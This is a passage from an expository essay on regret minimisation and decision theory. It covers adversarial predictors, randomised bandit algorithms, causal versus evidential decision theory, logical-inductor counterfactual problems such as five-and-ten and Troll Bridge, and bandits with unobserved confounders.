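which is smallest at f = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. So the regret of a deterministic learner grows at least as fast as a quarter of the number of rounds. The learner that achieves this minimum earns only 1/4 per round, half as much as one that always plays safe and has twice the regret.

Deterministic learners have the same trouble in ordinary bandit problems if the environment knows their algorithm. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round the environment gives a reward of 0 for the action the learner is about to take and 1 for the other. After T rounds the learner's total reward is 0. The total rewards of the two fixed actions add up to T, so the better one would have received at least T/2. An oblivious environment can do this too, by simulating the algorithm in advance and fixing all the rewards before the first round. Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues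 (2018) explain in *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* that deterministic algorithms are good enough when each action's rewards follow a fixed distribution, but that only randomised ones can be unpredictable enough to have no regret against an informed adversary.

### The contradiction for a perfect reasoner

The Simplified Adversarial Offer is also a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent maximises its expected reward. The theory assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical and mathematical truth. If the agent is a deterministic program, those truths include what it will choose.

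If the agent knows that it will choose the safe option, it also knows that the risky option has a reward of 1, which is more than the safe option's 1/2, so as a maximiser it chooses the risky option. If it knows that it will choose the risky option, it knows that this option has a reward of 0, so it chooses the safe one. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction, and Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that no such agent can comply with the theory in this problem.

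They call the offer extreme and unrealistic, and chose it for its simplicity. But in games between rational players, too, one player tries to predict what the other will do, and the other may benefit from proving the prediction wrong. If the players are AI systems, they might even know each other's source code.

An agent that does not try to deduce its own choice can avoid the contradiction. For example, Oesterheld and colleagues' bounded rational inductive agent learns from the rewards it actually receives, and so takes the safe option in almost every round.

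### How independent randomisation restores low regret

A program can also escape these problems by drawing its action at random, but only if it makes the draw itself and the environment cannot foresee the result. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, illustrate this with a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. An opponent who can foresee the robot's draws wins every game, but one who learns only the probabilities gains no advantage. If the robot's owner instead rolled a die himself and sent a robot that always plays the chosen move, either opponent could work out the move by analysing the robot.

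With this kind of hidden randomness, regret can also go to zero in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Exp4, an algorithm by Auer and colleagues that extends Exp3 to learning from a pool of strategies, or "experts". In each round, every expert recommends a probability for each action. Exp4 weights the experts and draws its action from the weighted average of their probabilities, as *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes. One variant also gives every action a minimum probability.

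Suppose there are two experts with equal weights. The first recommends the safe option with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, so Exp4 takes it with probability 0.55. If Exp4 draws the safe option and receives a reward of 0.5, it divides the reward by the probability of the draw, as Exp3 does, and credits the safe option with 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. It then multiplies this credit by the probability each expert gave the safe option, so the first expert receives 0.82 and the second 0.18. The weights grow exponentially with these credits, so Exp4 comes to follow the experts whose advice has led to the highest rewards.

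Auer and colleagues show that the expected regret of this method, compared with the best of N experts, is at most of order √(KT ln N) for K actions and T rounds. Going from ten experts to a thousand triples ln N, which multiplies the bound by only about 1.7. An expert can recommend the same action every time, so the bound also covers external regret.

The bound requires the environment to set each round's rewards without knowing the learner's random draw. Randomising helps with external regret only by hiding the learner's action from the environment, because for fixed rewards a mixture of two actions never earns more on average than the better one. Randomising also does not guarantee low policy regret, which in some adaptive environments grows in proportion to the number of rounds for every learner.

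### What low regret is worth in a variant of the offer

The following variant is an illustration, not a published result. Let q be the probability that the agent's program picks the safe option, which still pays 1/2. The predictor now runs the program once with fresh random numbers, and the risky option pays 1 if that run picks the safe option and 0 otherwise. The risky option therefore pays q on average, independently of the agent's own draw. The agent's expected reward is

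E(q) = q/2 + (1 − q)·q = 3q/2 − q².

Compared with the better option at the same q, the regret is

regret(q) = max(1/2, q) − E(q).

| q | Safe option pays | Risky option pays on average | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

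Regret is zero only at q = 1/2, where both options give the same expected reward, 1/2. The expected reward E(q) has slope 3/2 − 2q, so it is highest at q = 3/4, where it is 9/16 and the regret is 3/16. The regret is also 3/16 at q = 1/4, but the expected reward there is little more than half as large.

A no-regret learner that starts at the best policy moves away from it. At q = 3/4 the risky option has a higher reward than the safe one, so multiplicative weights shifts towards the risky option, which lowers q and the risky option's reward. With a learning rate of 1/2 and the options' average rewards as feedback, q falls to about 0.52 within 20 rounds and the learner's expected reward falls to 0.51. In the long run, the learner earns 1/2 per round, one ninth less than the best policy. A deterministic agent that always plays safe also earns 1/2, so in this problem the randomisation that removes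 all regret brings no extra reward.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, use a similar problem, the Adversarial Offer, to argue against causal decision theory. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right with probability 0.75, and he has no method of choosing that she cannot predict. The problem resembles an older puzzle, Death in Damascus, except that the buyer loses money in expectation if he takes a box.

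Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains $3 with probability 0.25. Its expected value is $0.75, so he loses $0.25 on average. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends buying nothing.

Causal decision theory recommends buying a box. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities, before he takes his own decision into account, that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so

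P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁.

These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The buyer's choice cannot change what is in the boxes, so by causal reasoning that box is worth at least $1.50, and buying it has an expected profit of at least $0.50. But once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller does not need to be very accurate. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in the boxes. The buyer will value one of them at $1.05 or more, and she will profit by an average of about five and a half cents per sale.

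In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists can reply that one-boxers received a better offer. This reply is weaker here, because the buyer could have kept his money by declining. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider losing money voluntarily more serious than earning less than followers of another theory, since a voluntary loss gives other people a reason to set up the problem.

Minimising regret does not protect a deterministic buyer from losing money either. If he repeatedly faces a perfect predictor and always declines, both boxes always contain $3. Buying either would have earned him $2, so his regret is $2 per round. If he alternates between the boxes, he loses $1 every round. Each box would have earned him $2 in half of the rounds and lost him $1 in the other half, an average gain of $0.50. His regret is therefore $1.50 per round, the lowest average a deterministic buyer can achieve.

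Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that if he pays her $0.20, she will not offer them. He knows that as a causal decision theorist he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. Refusing both offers would have cost him nothing. An arrangement that leads someone into a sure loss like this is called a Dutch book.

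Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a causal decision theorist does not lose any influence over the prediction between Monday and Tuesday, since the prediction was made on Sunday. She might say that plans often look different at different times. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, she would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, but afterwards she takes both boxes. In that case, however, she loses her influence over the prediction in between.

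### Replies from causal decision theorists

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer the objection that nobody can predict a causal decision theorist well enough by arguing that most people are somewhat predictable even when it harms them. They mention an online program for rock-paper-scissors that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program whose source code the seller knows, she can predict it perfectly however it works.

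Another reply is that the buyer should toss a coin. If the seller cannot predict the result, the buyer gets a full box half of the time and makes an average profit of $0.50. But ordinary causal decision theory never requires a coin toss, because it ranks tossing a coin between two boxes no higher than choosing the better one. A buyer who is indifferent between the boxes may therefore choose alphabetically, which the seller can predict.

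Some causal decision theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to someone who knows he will make it. None of the three options in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. A buyer who knows he will take box 1 would rather have box 2, and one who knows he will decline expects both boxes to be full, so he would rather buy one. Buying each box with probability 1/2 is ratifiable if the draw is unpredictable. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise, this is not ratifiable either, because a buyer who knows he will randomise would rather keep his dollar.

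The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends a version of causal decision theory in which an option is rational only if it has the highest expected value at the moment of choice. Schwarz explains in *More troublesome sequential choices* that the buyer then cannot rationally settle on either box or on declining, because each decision would make another option look better, so he should remain undecided. If the predictor cannot foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit, should refuse to pay the $0.20, and will do better than an evidential decision theorist. This part of the defence relies on unpredictability, just as low regret does.

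If the predictor can foresee the outcome, Schwarz finds no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He thinks buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand someone who said that no norm of rationality applies here. In that case, a person who expects to foolishly buy a box on Tuesday may sensibly pay $0.20 on Monday. This avoids recommending the sure loss, but the theory no longer gives a predictable buyer any guidance for Tuesday.

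Oesterheld and Conitzer also discuss ways to change the theory. A buyer who followed on Tuesday the plan he would have chosen on Monday would not pay the $0.20, but he would still lose money in the original offer, which involves only one decision. He could instead consider several probability distributions, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is, and judge each option by the distribution under which it does worst. He would then decline to buy, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This repair seems more promising because the buyer doesn't need a coin and doesn't have to give up two-boxing.

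### An argument that does not rely on exploitation

Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that rational people cannot be led into a sure loss. In his example, an agent can take an envelope with $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, which together contain $100. If a reliable predictor forecast A, the $100 is in B, and if it forecast B, the $100 is in A. If it forecast the envelope, each box contains $50. The causal expected values of the two boxes always add to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and causal decision theory never recommends the envelope.

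Now suppose the agent must first choose between two rooms. In Room 1 she gets $35, and in Room 2 she faces the problem with the envelope. A causal decision theorist prefers Room 1, because she knows that in Room 2 she would take a box and almost certainly find it empty. Spencer argues that this violates a principle that he thinks rational agents satisfy: if one decision has an option that is sure to pay a given amount, and every option in another decision pays less, they always prefer to face the first. Room 2 has an option that is sure to pay $40, and having further options should not make it worse for someone who will choose well.

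Spencer does not think a sure loss proves irrationality, because of a case he adapts from Ahmed. An agent takes an opaque box, either alone or with a transparent box containing $10. The opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor forecast that she would take it alone, and a debt of $50 otherwise. She must then either risk $75 to win $25 by betting that the forecast was right, or risk $25 to win $75 by betting that it was wrong. A causal decision theorist may well take both boxes and bet that the forecast was right, which loses $15 for certain, although taking one box and betting that it was wrong would gain $25 for certain. Spencer considers both of her choices rational and compares them to the moves of two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each choose rationally and together end up worse off. If he is right, the sure loss of $0.20 is weaker evidence against causal decision theory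 than it seems, and the argument has to rest on a principle like his.

Minimising regret means taking the envelope, as Spencer recommends, at least for deterministic choices and a perfect predictor. Taking a box forgoes the $100 in the other, while taking the envelope forgoes only $10. External regret and causal decision theory both hold the predictor's action fixed, but they can still lead to different choices.

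Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, attributes the conflict with Spencer's principle to the fact that causal decision theorists usually evaluate present and future acts in different ways. Evaluating both in the same way satisfies the principle in Spencer's problem, but Rothfus shows that this is not enough to satisfy it in general.

### Does rationality require randomising?

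Oesterheld and colleagues concede that software can almost always randomise independently. To predict its random choices, an adversary would need the source code and the exact state of the machine and of every random input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. Designers of ordinary learning algorithms therefore have a reason to include a good source of randomness, as algorithms like Exp4 already do, since low regret is impossible without randomisation.

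They still object to making randomisation a requirement of rationality, because a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent faces. It would be odd if the theory worked only because agents without private randomness happen to be rare. This objection seems sound for a general theory. A deterministic program whose code others can read can still choose better or worse, and a standard it cannot meet does not help it to choose. Aiming for the lowest regret available to it can also lead such a program to choose badly. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, this means taking the risky option in half of the rounds and earning 1/4 instead of 1/2.

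An environment can also penalise randomising. Suppose it makes the Simplified Adversarial Offer to deterministic programs but pays nothing for either option if the program randomises. Exp4 gives every action a minimum probability, so it would receive nothing in any round. Its regret would be zero, because the other option would have paid nothing either. A program that always takes the safe option would earn 1/2 per round, but its regret would also be 1/2 per round.

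Such an environment responds to the agent's action probabilities, which are part of how the agent behaves. This makes it fairer than an environment that penalises an arbitrary feature of the agent's program, such as the language it is written in. Nozick's own version of Newcomb's problem already penalises random choices.

Hidden randomness can leave an agent worse off even when nobody sets out to penalise it. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, it keeps her money. Without more information she refuses, because defecting is always better for Bob. But if she can first pay $2,000 for an analysis that reveals what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which both she and Bob do better than if she refuses.

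If the analysis reveals only the robot's probabilities, this equilibrium disappears. Once Alice has paid for the analysis, she will lend whenever the robot cooperates at least five times out of six, since a 5/6 chance of gaining $20,000 balances a 1/6 chance of losing $100,000. Bob therefore has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often than that. But Alice then only breaks even on the loan and does not recover the $2,000 fee for the analysis, so she stops paying for it. Bob is then better off with a robot that always defects, and Alice refuses to lend. Bob would be better off if his robot's draws were predictable. Kovařík and colleagues find other games in which hidden randomness helps both players, for instance when the agent under analysis needs some privacy to cooperate.

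## Estimating what an action never taken would have paid

In the examples so far, a formula gave the reward of every action, including those the learner did not take. Under bandit feedback, the learner has no such formula and must estimate the rewards of the other actions. Exp3 can do this only because it tries each action occasionally. If an action has probability zero, the learner never observes its reward, and a wrong estimate may never be corrected.

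Agents that reason about their own behaviour have a similar problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent cannot estimate the reward of an action by conditioning on taking it if the agent knows it will not take that action. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is then 0/0.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that an apparently reasonable agent can take the $5 every time. The agent gets its expectations from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about what a program will output, and improves them over time. The algorithm works like a betting market. Simple programs trade bets on the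 statements, the prices serve as probabilities, and no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

The reward is a tenth of the amount taken, so taking 5 gives 0.5 and taking 10 gives 1. In each round the agent looks up its expected reward given that it takes 5 and given that it takes 10. It takes 5 if the first is higher and 10 otherwise.

These expectations are the prices of conditional bets, which the market cancels and refunds if the condition turns out to be false. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses it to hold the price for taking 5 at about 0.5 and the price for taking 10 at about 0. The agent takes 5 and receives 0.5. The trader loses nothing on its bets about taking 5, because they were accurate, and the market refunds its bets about taking 10, so it can do the same in the next round. Another trader may bet correctly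 that taking 10 would yield 1, but the market refunds those bets too, so that trader never becomes rich enough to move the price.

The agent's true regret is 0.5 per round, but it would calculate −0.5 from its own estimates, because it received 0.5 and believes the other bill would have brought nothing.

Garrabrant proves only that some logical inductors behave like this. In a discussion below the post, Sam Eisenstat explains that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often assume something like a worst case, here a hostile trader with enough money. Eisenstat adds that in this example, a logical inductor would take the $10 if it were certain of everything already proved and consistent in how it combines statements. This works because the agent can prove what each bill pays, but the example is meant to stand for problems in which the agent can't do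 so and has to generalise from experience.

An agent that relies entirely on proofs can also go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "taking 5 pays x, and taking 10 pays y". It takes 5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes 10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes 5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof and take 10.

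The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". Suppose P is provable. Then:

1. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.

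So if P is provable, it is true. The system can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. The agent finds this proof, which Demski and Garrabrant call spurious, and takes the $5. An agent that searches for the shortest proofs first would take the $10 here, but they warn that spurious proofs can also be short, and don't get much longer when the environment becomes harder to predict.

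A little uncertainty about one's own choice avoids the division by zero, but it does not make the estimates sensible. In another of their examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, so it can expect other bad consequences too. The resulting estimate for going right is well defined and may even be correct as a conditional expectation. But an agent that always goes left because of this estimate has learned nothing about the path on the right.

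### What exploration repairs

One reader of Garrabrant's post suggested giving traders enough money before each decision to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this would not be enough, because the hostile trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, whatever probability the market assigns to that action.

Exploration makes this happen. Garrabrant's modified agent takes any action to which its logical inductor gives a probability below some small number ε, and otherwise chooses as before. It now occasionally takes the $10, and each time the hostile trader loses money for having priced a reward of 1 at almost nothing. The price rises, and the agent eventually takes the $10 in all but a fraction ε of the rounds. With ε = 0.01, exploring lowers its average reward per round by at most 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

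This rule also prevents the agent from predicting when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant think exploration works only if the agent can't predict it. An agent that knew it was not about to explore could treat the current round as a different kind of case, where the results of its exploration don't apply.

Exploring does little harm when the worst outcome is getting a $5 bill, but an agent that explores across many different decisions will eventually try something disastrous. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a 2021 essay by Demski, gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which an agent forced to explore would sooner or later press. Demski would prefer agents to experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk.

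### Exploration that the predictor does not foresee

Even when exploring is safe, it reveals only the reward an action brings when the agent takes it unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job, whose interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would not steal. The interviewer may still hire an applicant that steals only as a rare random experiment, so stealing may look profitable whenever the applicant tries it. If the applicant normally stole, the interviewer would not hire it.

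Garrabrant gives an example with numbers. The agent again takes 5 or 10, but its reward is now

(A + 100·P(A = 5))/1000,

where A is the amount it takes and P(A = 5) is the probability that its own logical inductor gives to its taking 5. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. Taking 5 corresponds to one-boxing.

| P(A = 5) | Taking 5 pays | Taking 10 pays |
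|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |

Suppose the agent starts out taking 5 almost every time. It usually receives 0.104, but when it occasionally explores by taking 10, it receives 0.109. It concludes that 10 is better and begins to take it more often. As the probability of 5 falls, both rewards fall, but the reward for 10 is still 0.005 higher in every row. The agent ends up taking 10 almost every time, for a reward of about 0.01. An agent that reliably took 5 would get about 0.105, roughly ten times as much.

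The agent's estimates here are accurate, unlike in the five-and-ten problem, where exploration corrected a false one. For any given prediction, taking 10 pays 0.005 more than taking 5, which is the difference that external regret measures. But the agent never learns from exploration what it would earn by reliably taking 5, because the prediction does not change when it explores. Garrabrant expects the same thing in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts by cooperating, its random defections pay because they are unrelated to the opponent's predictions. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent then learns to expect defection.

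If the predictor could also foresee exploration, taking 5 would yield 0.105 whenever the agent tried it, and taking 10 would yield 0.01. The agent would then learn to take 5, as a learner with bandit feedback learns to one-box against a predictor of acts.

But Garrabrant's other obstacle shows that foreseeing the exploration is not always enough. In each round, the agent learns the value of a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which the predictor does not know. The reward is

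(A + b·100·Q(A = 5 | b = 0))/1000,

where Q is the predictor's probability that the agent takes 5 when b is 0. So if b is 1, the agent gets a large extra reward for what it would have done if b had been 0. The best policy is to take 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1. This pays 0.005 in half of the rounds and 0.11 in the other half, an average of 0.0575. But when b is 0, the agent sees only that taking 5 costs it 0.005, and when b is 1, nothing it does in that round can affect the prediction. It therefore learns to take 10 in both cases and gets 0.01. Garrabrant compares this to keeping secrets. It can be worth refusing to answer a question even when one has nothing to hide, so that a refusal gives nothing away when one does.

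*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, by Benson-Tilsen, presents as a natural baseline a scheme in which every trader predicts what would follow from each possible action. The scheme can score only the predictions about the action the agent took, so a trader can be right about those and quite wrong about the rest. Benson-Tilsen therefore writes that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals". Nisan Stiennon has proposed an environment for testing estimates for untaken actions. The agent states the reward it expects from each action, and the environment usually carries out the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by substituting a random one. However, the agent also makes an observation that may reveal whether it is exploring. Ignoring the observation wastes information, but using it means that some actions again have probability zero.

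### An argument from sure loss

When the predictor knows more than the agent, conditional expectations and causal counterfactuals can differ a great deal. Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent should not allow this, because a bookmaker can make it lose money for certain if its counterfactual expected reward from an action differs from its expected reward conditional on taking that action.

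A small version of Newcomb's problem, which Demski uses for another purpose, illustrates the argument. The transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if a perfect predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. Conditional on taking both, it expects $1. If it instead holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, as causal decision theory does, it expects 0.5 × $10 + $1 = $6 from taking both.

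Before the agent decides, the bookmaker offers it a bet that pays $6 minus whatever the agent finds in the boxes if it takes both, and pays nothing if it takes one. The agent is only predicting its own behaviour, so it uses conditional expectations. It assigns probability one half to taking both boxes, in which case it expects to find $1 and collect $5 from the bet. It therefore values the bet at $2.50 and buys it for $2.

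At the moment of decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $1. The agent evaluates its options by its counterfactual expectations. If it takes both boxes, it expects to find $6, so the bet would pay nothing. If it takes one box, the bet is void. The bet seems worthless in either case, so the agent sells it and has lost $1 whichever option it chooses.

The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's estimates, not what it will choose. When the conditional expectation is the higher estimate, the reverse bet has the same effect. The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example also loses money because he values a purchase differently before and during the decision. Demski's argument is more general because it applies to any theory of counterfactuals that departs from conditional expectations, whether or not the theory is about physical causes.

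The argument requires the agent to be uncertain about what it will do. A causal decision theorist who is sure that she will take both boxes expects $1 from that choice by either method. The two methods disagree only about taking one box, and no one can sell her a bet on something she is certain not to do. Demski replies that realistic agents are rarely certain of their own choices. But the less likely the action, the less the bookmaker can win. If the agent gave taking both boxes a probability of 0.01, the bet would be worth about ten cents to it. And if the uncertainty comes only from exploration, the loss may not be certain, because an exploring agent may take both boxes without having sold the bet, which then pays out.

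The argument also does not help the agent in Garrabrant's example. That agent knows P(A = 5), so its conditional expectations also favour taking 10 by 0.005. A bookmaker has no gap to exploit, yet the agent still earns about 0.01 instead of 0.105. Avoiding sure losses may be necessary for good counterfactuals, but it does not guarantee high rewards.

Demski also asks whether experience would close the gap. Suppose the agent plays the small Newcomb problem repeatedly, and its betting market includes a causal trader and an evidential trader. After the agent takes one box and finds $10, the causal trader estimates that both boxes would have paid $11, and the evidential trader estimates $1. If the market keeps a price for "what both boxes would have paid", nothing the agent observes contradicts the $11, which is also the figure external regret would use. The evidential trader probably loses whatever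 it staked on $1. If bets were refundable, the market would settle only those about the action taken and refund the rest. The causal trader, which expected $5 from one box and $6 from both, would be wrong every time. Demski leaves the details of both cases open.

### Troll Bridge

If counterfactual expectations must equal conditional ones, the simplest policy is to use conditional expectations for everything. The Troll Bridge problem is an objection to this policy. *Troll Bridge* uses a story to present results found by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth +10 and staying behind is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10.

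In the probabilistic version, the agent is certain of everything it can prove. It normally takes the action with the higher conditional expectation and stays behind if there is a tie. To avoid dividing by zero, it also takes any action to which it assigns probability zero. This rule is called the chicken rule, and it plays the same role as exploration. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. An agent with sound reasoning would never cross for that reason, so it seems that it could cross and collect 10.

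But the agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. My expected value for crossing was −10, which is worse than 0, so I can't have crossed because it looked better. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. Then the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.

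By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove that crossing leads to −10, so it doesn't cross. It would still refuse if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001, because it is certain that the explosion would happen if it crossed.

Exploration does not help if the troll also punishes crossings that result from exploring. An agent based on a logical inductor may cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then discover the proof and stop. An ordinary reinforcement learner does not reason about proofs, so nothing forces it to conclude that crossing is bad. Its behaviour depends on its initial estimate for crossing. If the estimate is high, it crosses from the beginning and continues to do so, but if the estimate is low, it may never learn to cross, because the troll blows up the bridge whenever it explores.

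Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that knows it would cross only after a mistake in its logic is right to expect trouble when it finds itself crossing. Demski accepts much of this for an agent that acts only on proofs, since such an agent can never prove its own logic consistent. The probabilistic agent is harder to defend, because it ought to be able to take a calculated risk.

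Demski compares it to a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she should keep her queen safe. A spectator who knew nothing else about her could reasonably make the same prediction. But it is circular for her to evaluate the move this way, because the move is bad only if she is a poor player, and the only evidence that she is one would be her making it. Another reader also distinguishes the counterfactuals that suit an observer from those that suit the agent.

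An agent with separate counterfactual expectations can avoid the argument's conclusion. Demski considers a permissive theory that places almost no constraints on these expectations beyond requiring the one for the action taken to match what happens. Under this theory, the agent can expect 10 from crossing even while supposing that crossing provably leads to −10. The proof then fails at step 2, since the agent might have crossed because crossing looked better. But the permissive theory also allows the gap that the bookmaker exploits.

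Demski would prefer the two expectations to agree in every situation that actually arises, without the agent calculating one from the other. On the bridge, the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing would stay at 10 throughout the hypothetical argument, so the proof would fail. Nothing would then lower the conditional expectation, which could also be 10. The agent would cross, and a bookmaker would find no difference to exploit. This solution still lacks a rule that makes the two expectations agree in the end without forcing them to agree inside the hypothetical argument.

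For the other solution, Demski suggests treating the refundable bets as basic and letting their prices depend on how such bets have turned out. Normally, the price of a refundable bet on B conditional on A follows from the probabilities of A and of A and B together, so a proof that A implies B immediately raises the price to 1. Under Demski's suggestion, if crossing has never led to an explosion, the price of a bet on an explosion conditional on crossing could stay low despite a proof that crossing implies an explosion. This solution gives up the usual definition of conditional probability, and the agent would probably still need the chicken rule.

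Demski had not worked out either solution in detail. The sure-loss argument and Troll Bridge seem to me to conflict strongly enough that the definition of regret should not assume a theory of counterfactuals. Oesterheld and colleagues do without one in their work on bounded rational inductive agents by leaving the rewards of untaken actions undefined.

### The greedy casino

Researchers in causal inference have studied a more practical case in which the usual estimates mislead a learner. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl describe a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has found that two things predict which machine a gambler will want to play, namely whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. Each is true half of the time, independently of the other. The gamblers are not aware of either influence. The casino's machines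 can detect both and set their chances of paying out accordingly:

| Gambler | Blinking | Inclined to play | M1 pays out | M2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | No | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Yes | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | No | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Yes | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

All four situations are equally likely, so the average success rates are:

- following the inclination: (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 0.15
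- choosing at random: 0.30, since each machine pays out 0.30 on average over the four rows
- going against the inclination: (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 0.45

The law in this story requires a payout rate of at least 30 per cent. Inspectors send gamblers to machines at random, find a rate of exactly 30 per cent and are satisfied, but gamblers who choose their own machines win only 15 per cent of the time.

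Standard bandit algorithms, including Exp3, do no better than the inspectors. They compare the two machines' average payouts, which are equal, so they have no basis for preferring either. In simulations by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, these algorithms chose the better machine no more often than chance. External regret does not reveal the problem either. Each fixed action pays 0.30 on average, so a learner that chooses at random has no regret in the long run, even though it would earn 0.15 more per round by going against the inclination.

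The remedy is to treat the inclination as information. Just before pulling a lever, the gambler notes which machine she was about to play and asks what each machine would pay given that inclination:

a* = argmaxₐ E(Y if she plays a | she is inclined to play x).

Here Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If she is inclined to play M1, she is in the first or the last row of the table, where M1 pays 0.15 on average and M2 pays 0.45. If she is inclined to play M2, the averages are reversed, so she should always switch to the other machine. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl called this rule the regret decision criterion, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call it the counterfactual decision criterion in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*.

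She can estimate these numbers without knowing about the drink or the lights. One way is to note her inclination, choose a machine at random, and keep separate averages for each inclination. With two machines, she can also combine the inspectors' data with observations of ordinary gamblers. Half of the gamblers are inclined to play M1, and those who do so win 15 per cent of the time. If z is what M1 would pay the other half, the inspectors' average implies that

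0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × z,

so z = 0.45. This is an estimate of what M1 would pay people who, left to themselves, never play it. The random trial makes it possible, because it includes such people even though it does not identify them. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl built the criterion into Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, and report that the new version learned efficiently in their simulations.

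Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that taking the inclination into account can never lower the best achievable reward, because a policy can ignore it. Doing so brings no advantage if nothing hidden influences both the inclination and the reward. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) extends the result to a wider class of counterfactual actions. Regret keeps its usual form there, but it is measured against the best counterfactual action instead of the best ordinary one.

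*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) doubts that learning software often has this problem. A gambler may not know what causes her intentions, but a program's interface defines its possible inputs, so a learner with access to that interface can probably observe what causes the program's decisions. This seems right for a program that acts alone, but the argument is weaker when the program advises a person. For instance, doctors may prescribe an expensive drug more often to wealthy patients, who would have recovered anyway. The doctor's first choice of treatment then contains information about the patient that the program lacks. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee therefore study when a system should ask for the human's intended action, given that each request makes the system less autonomous.

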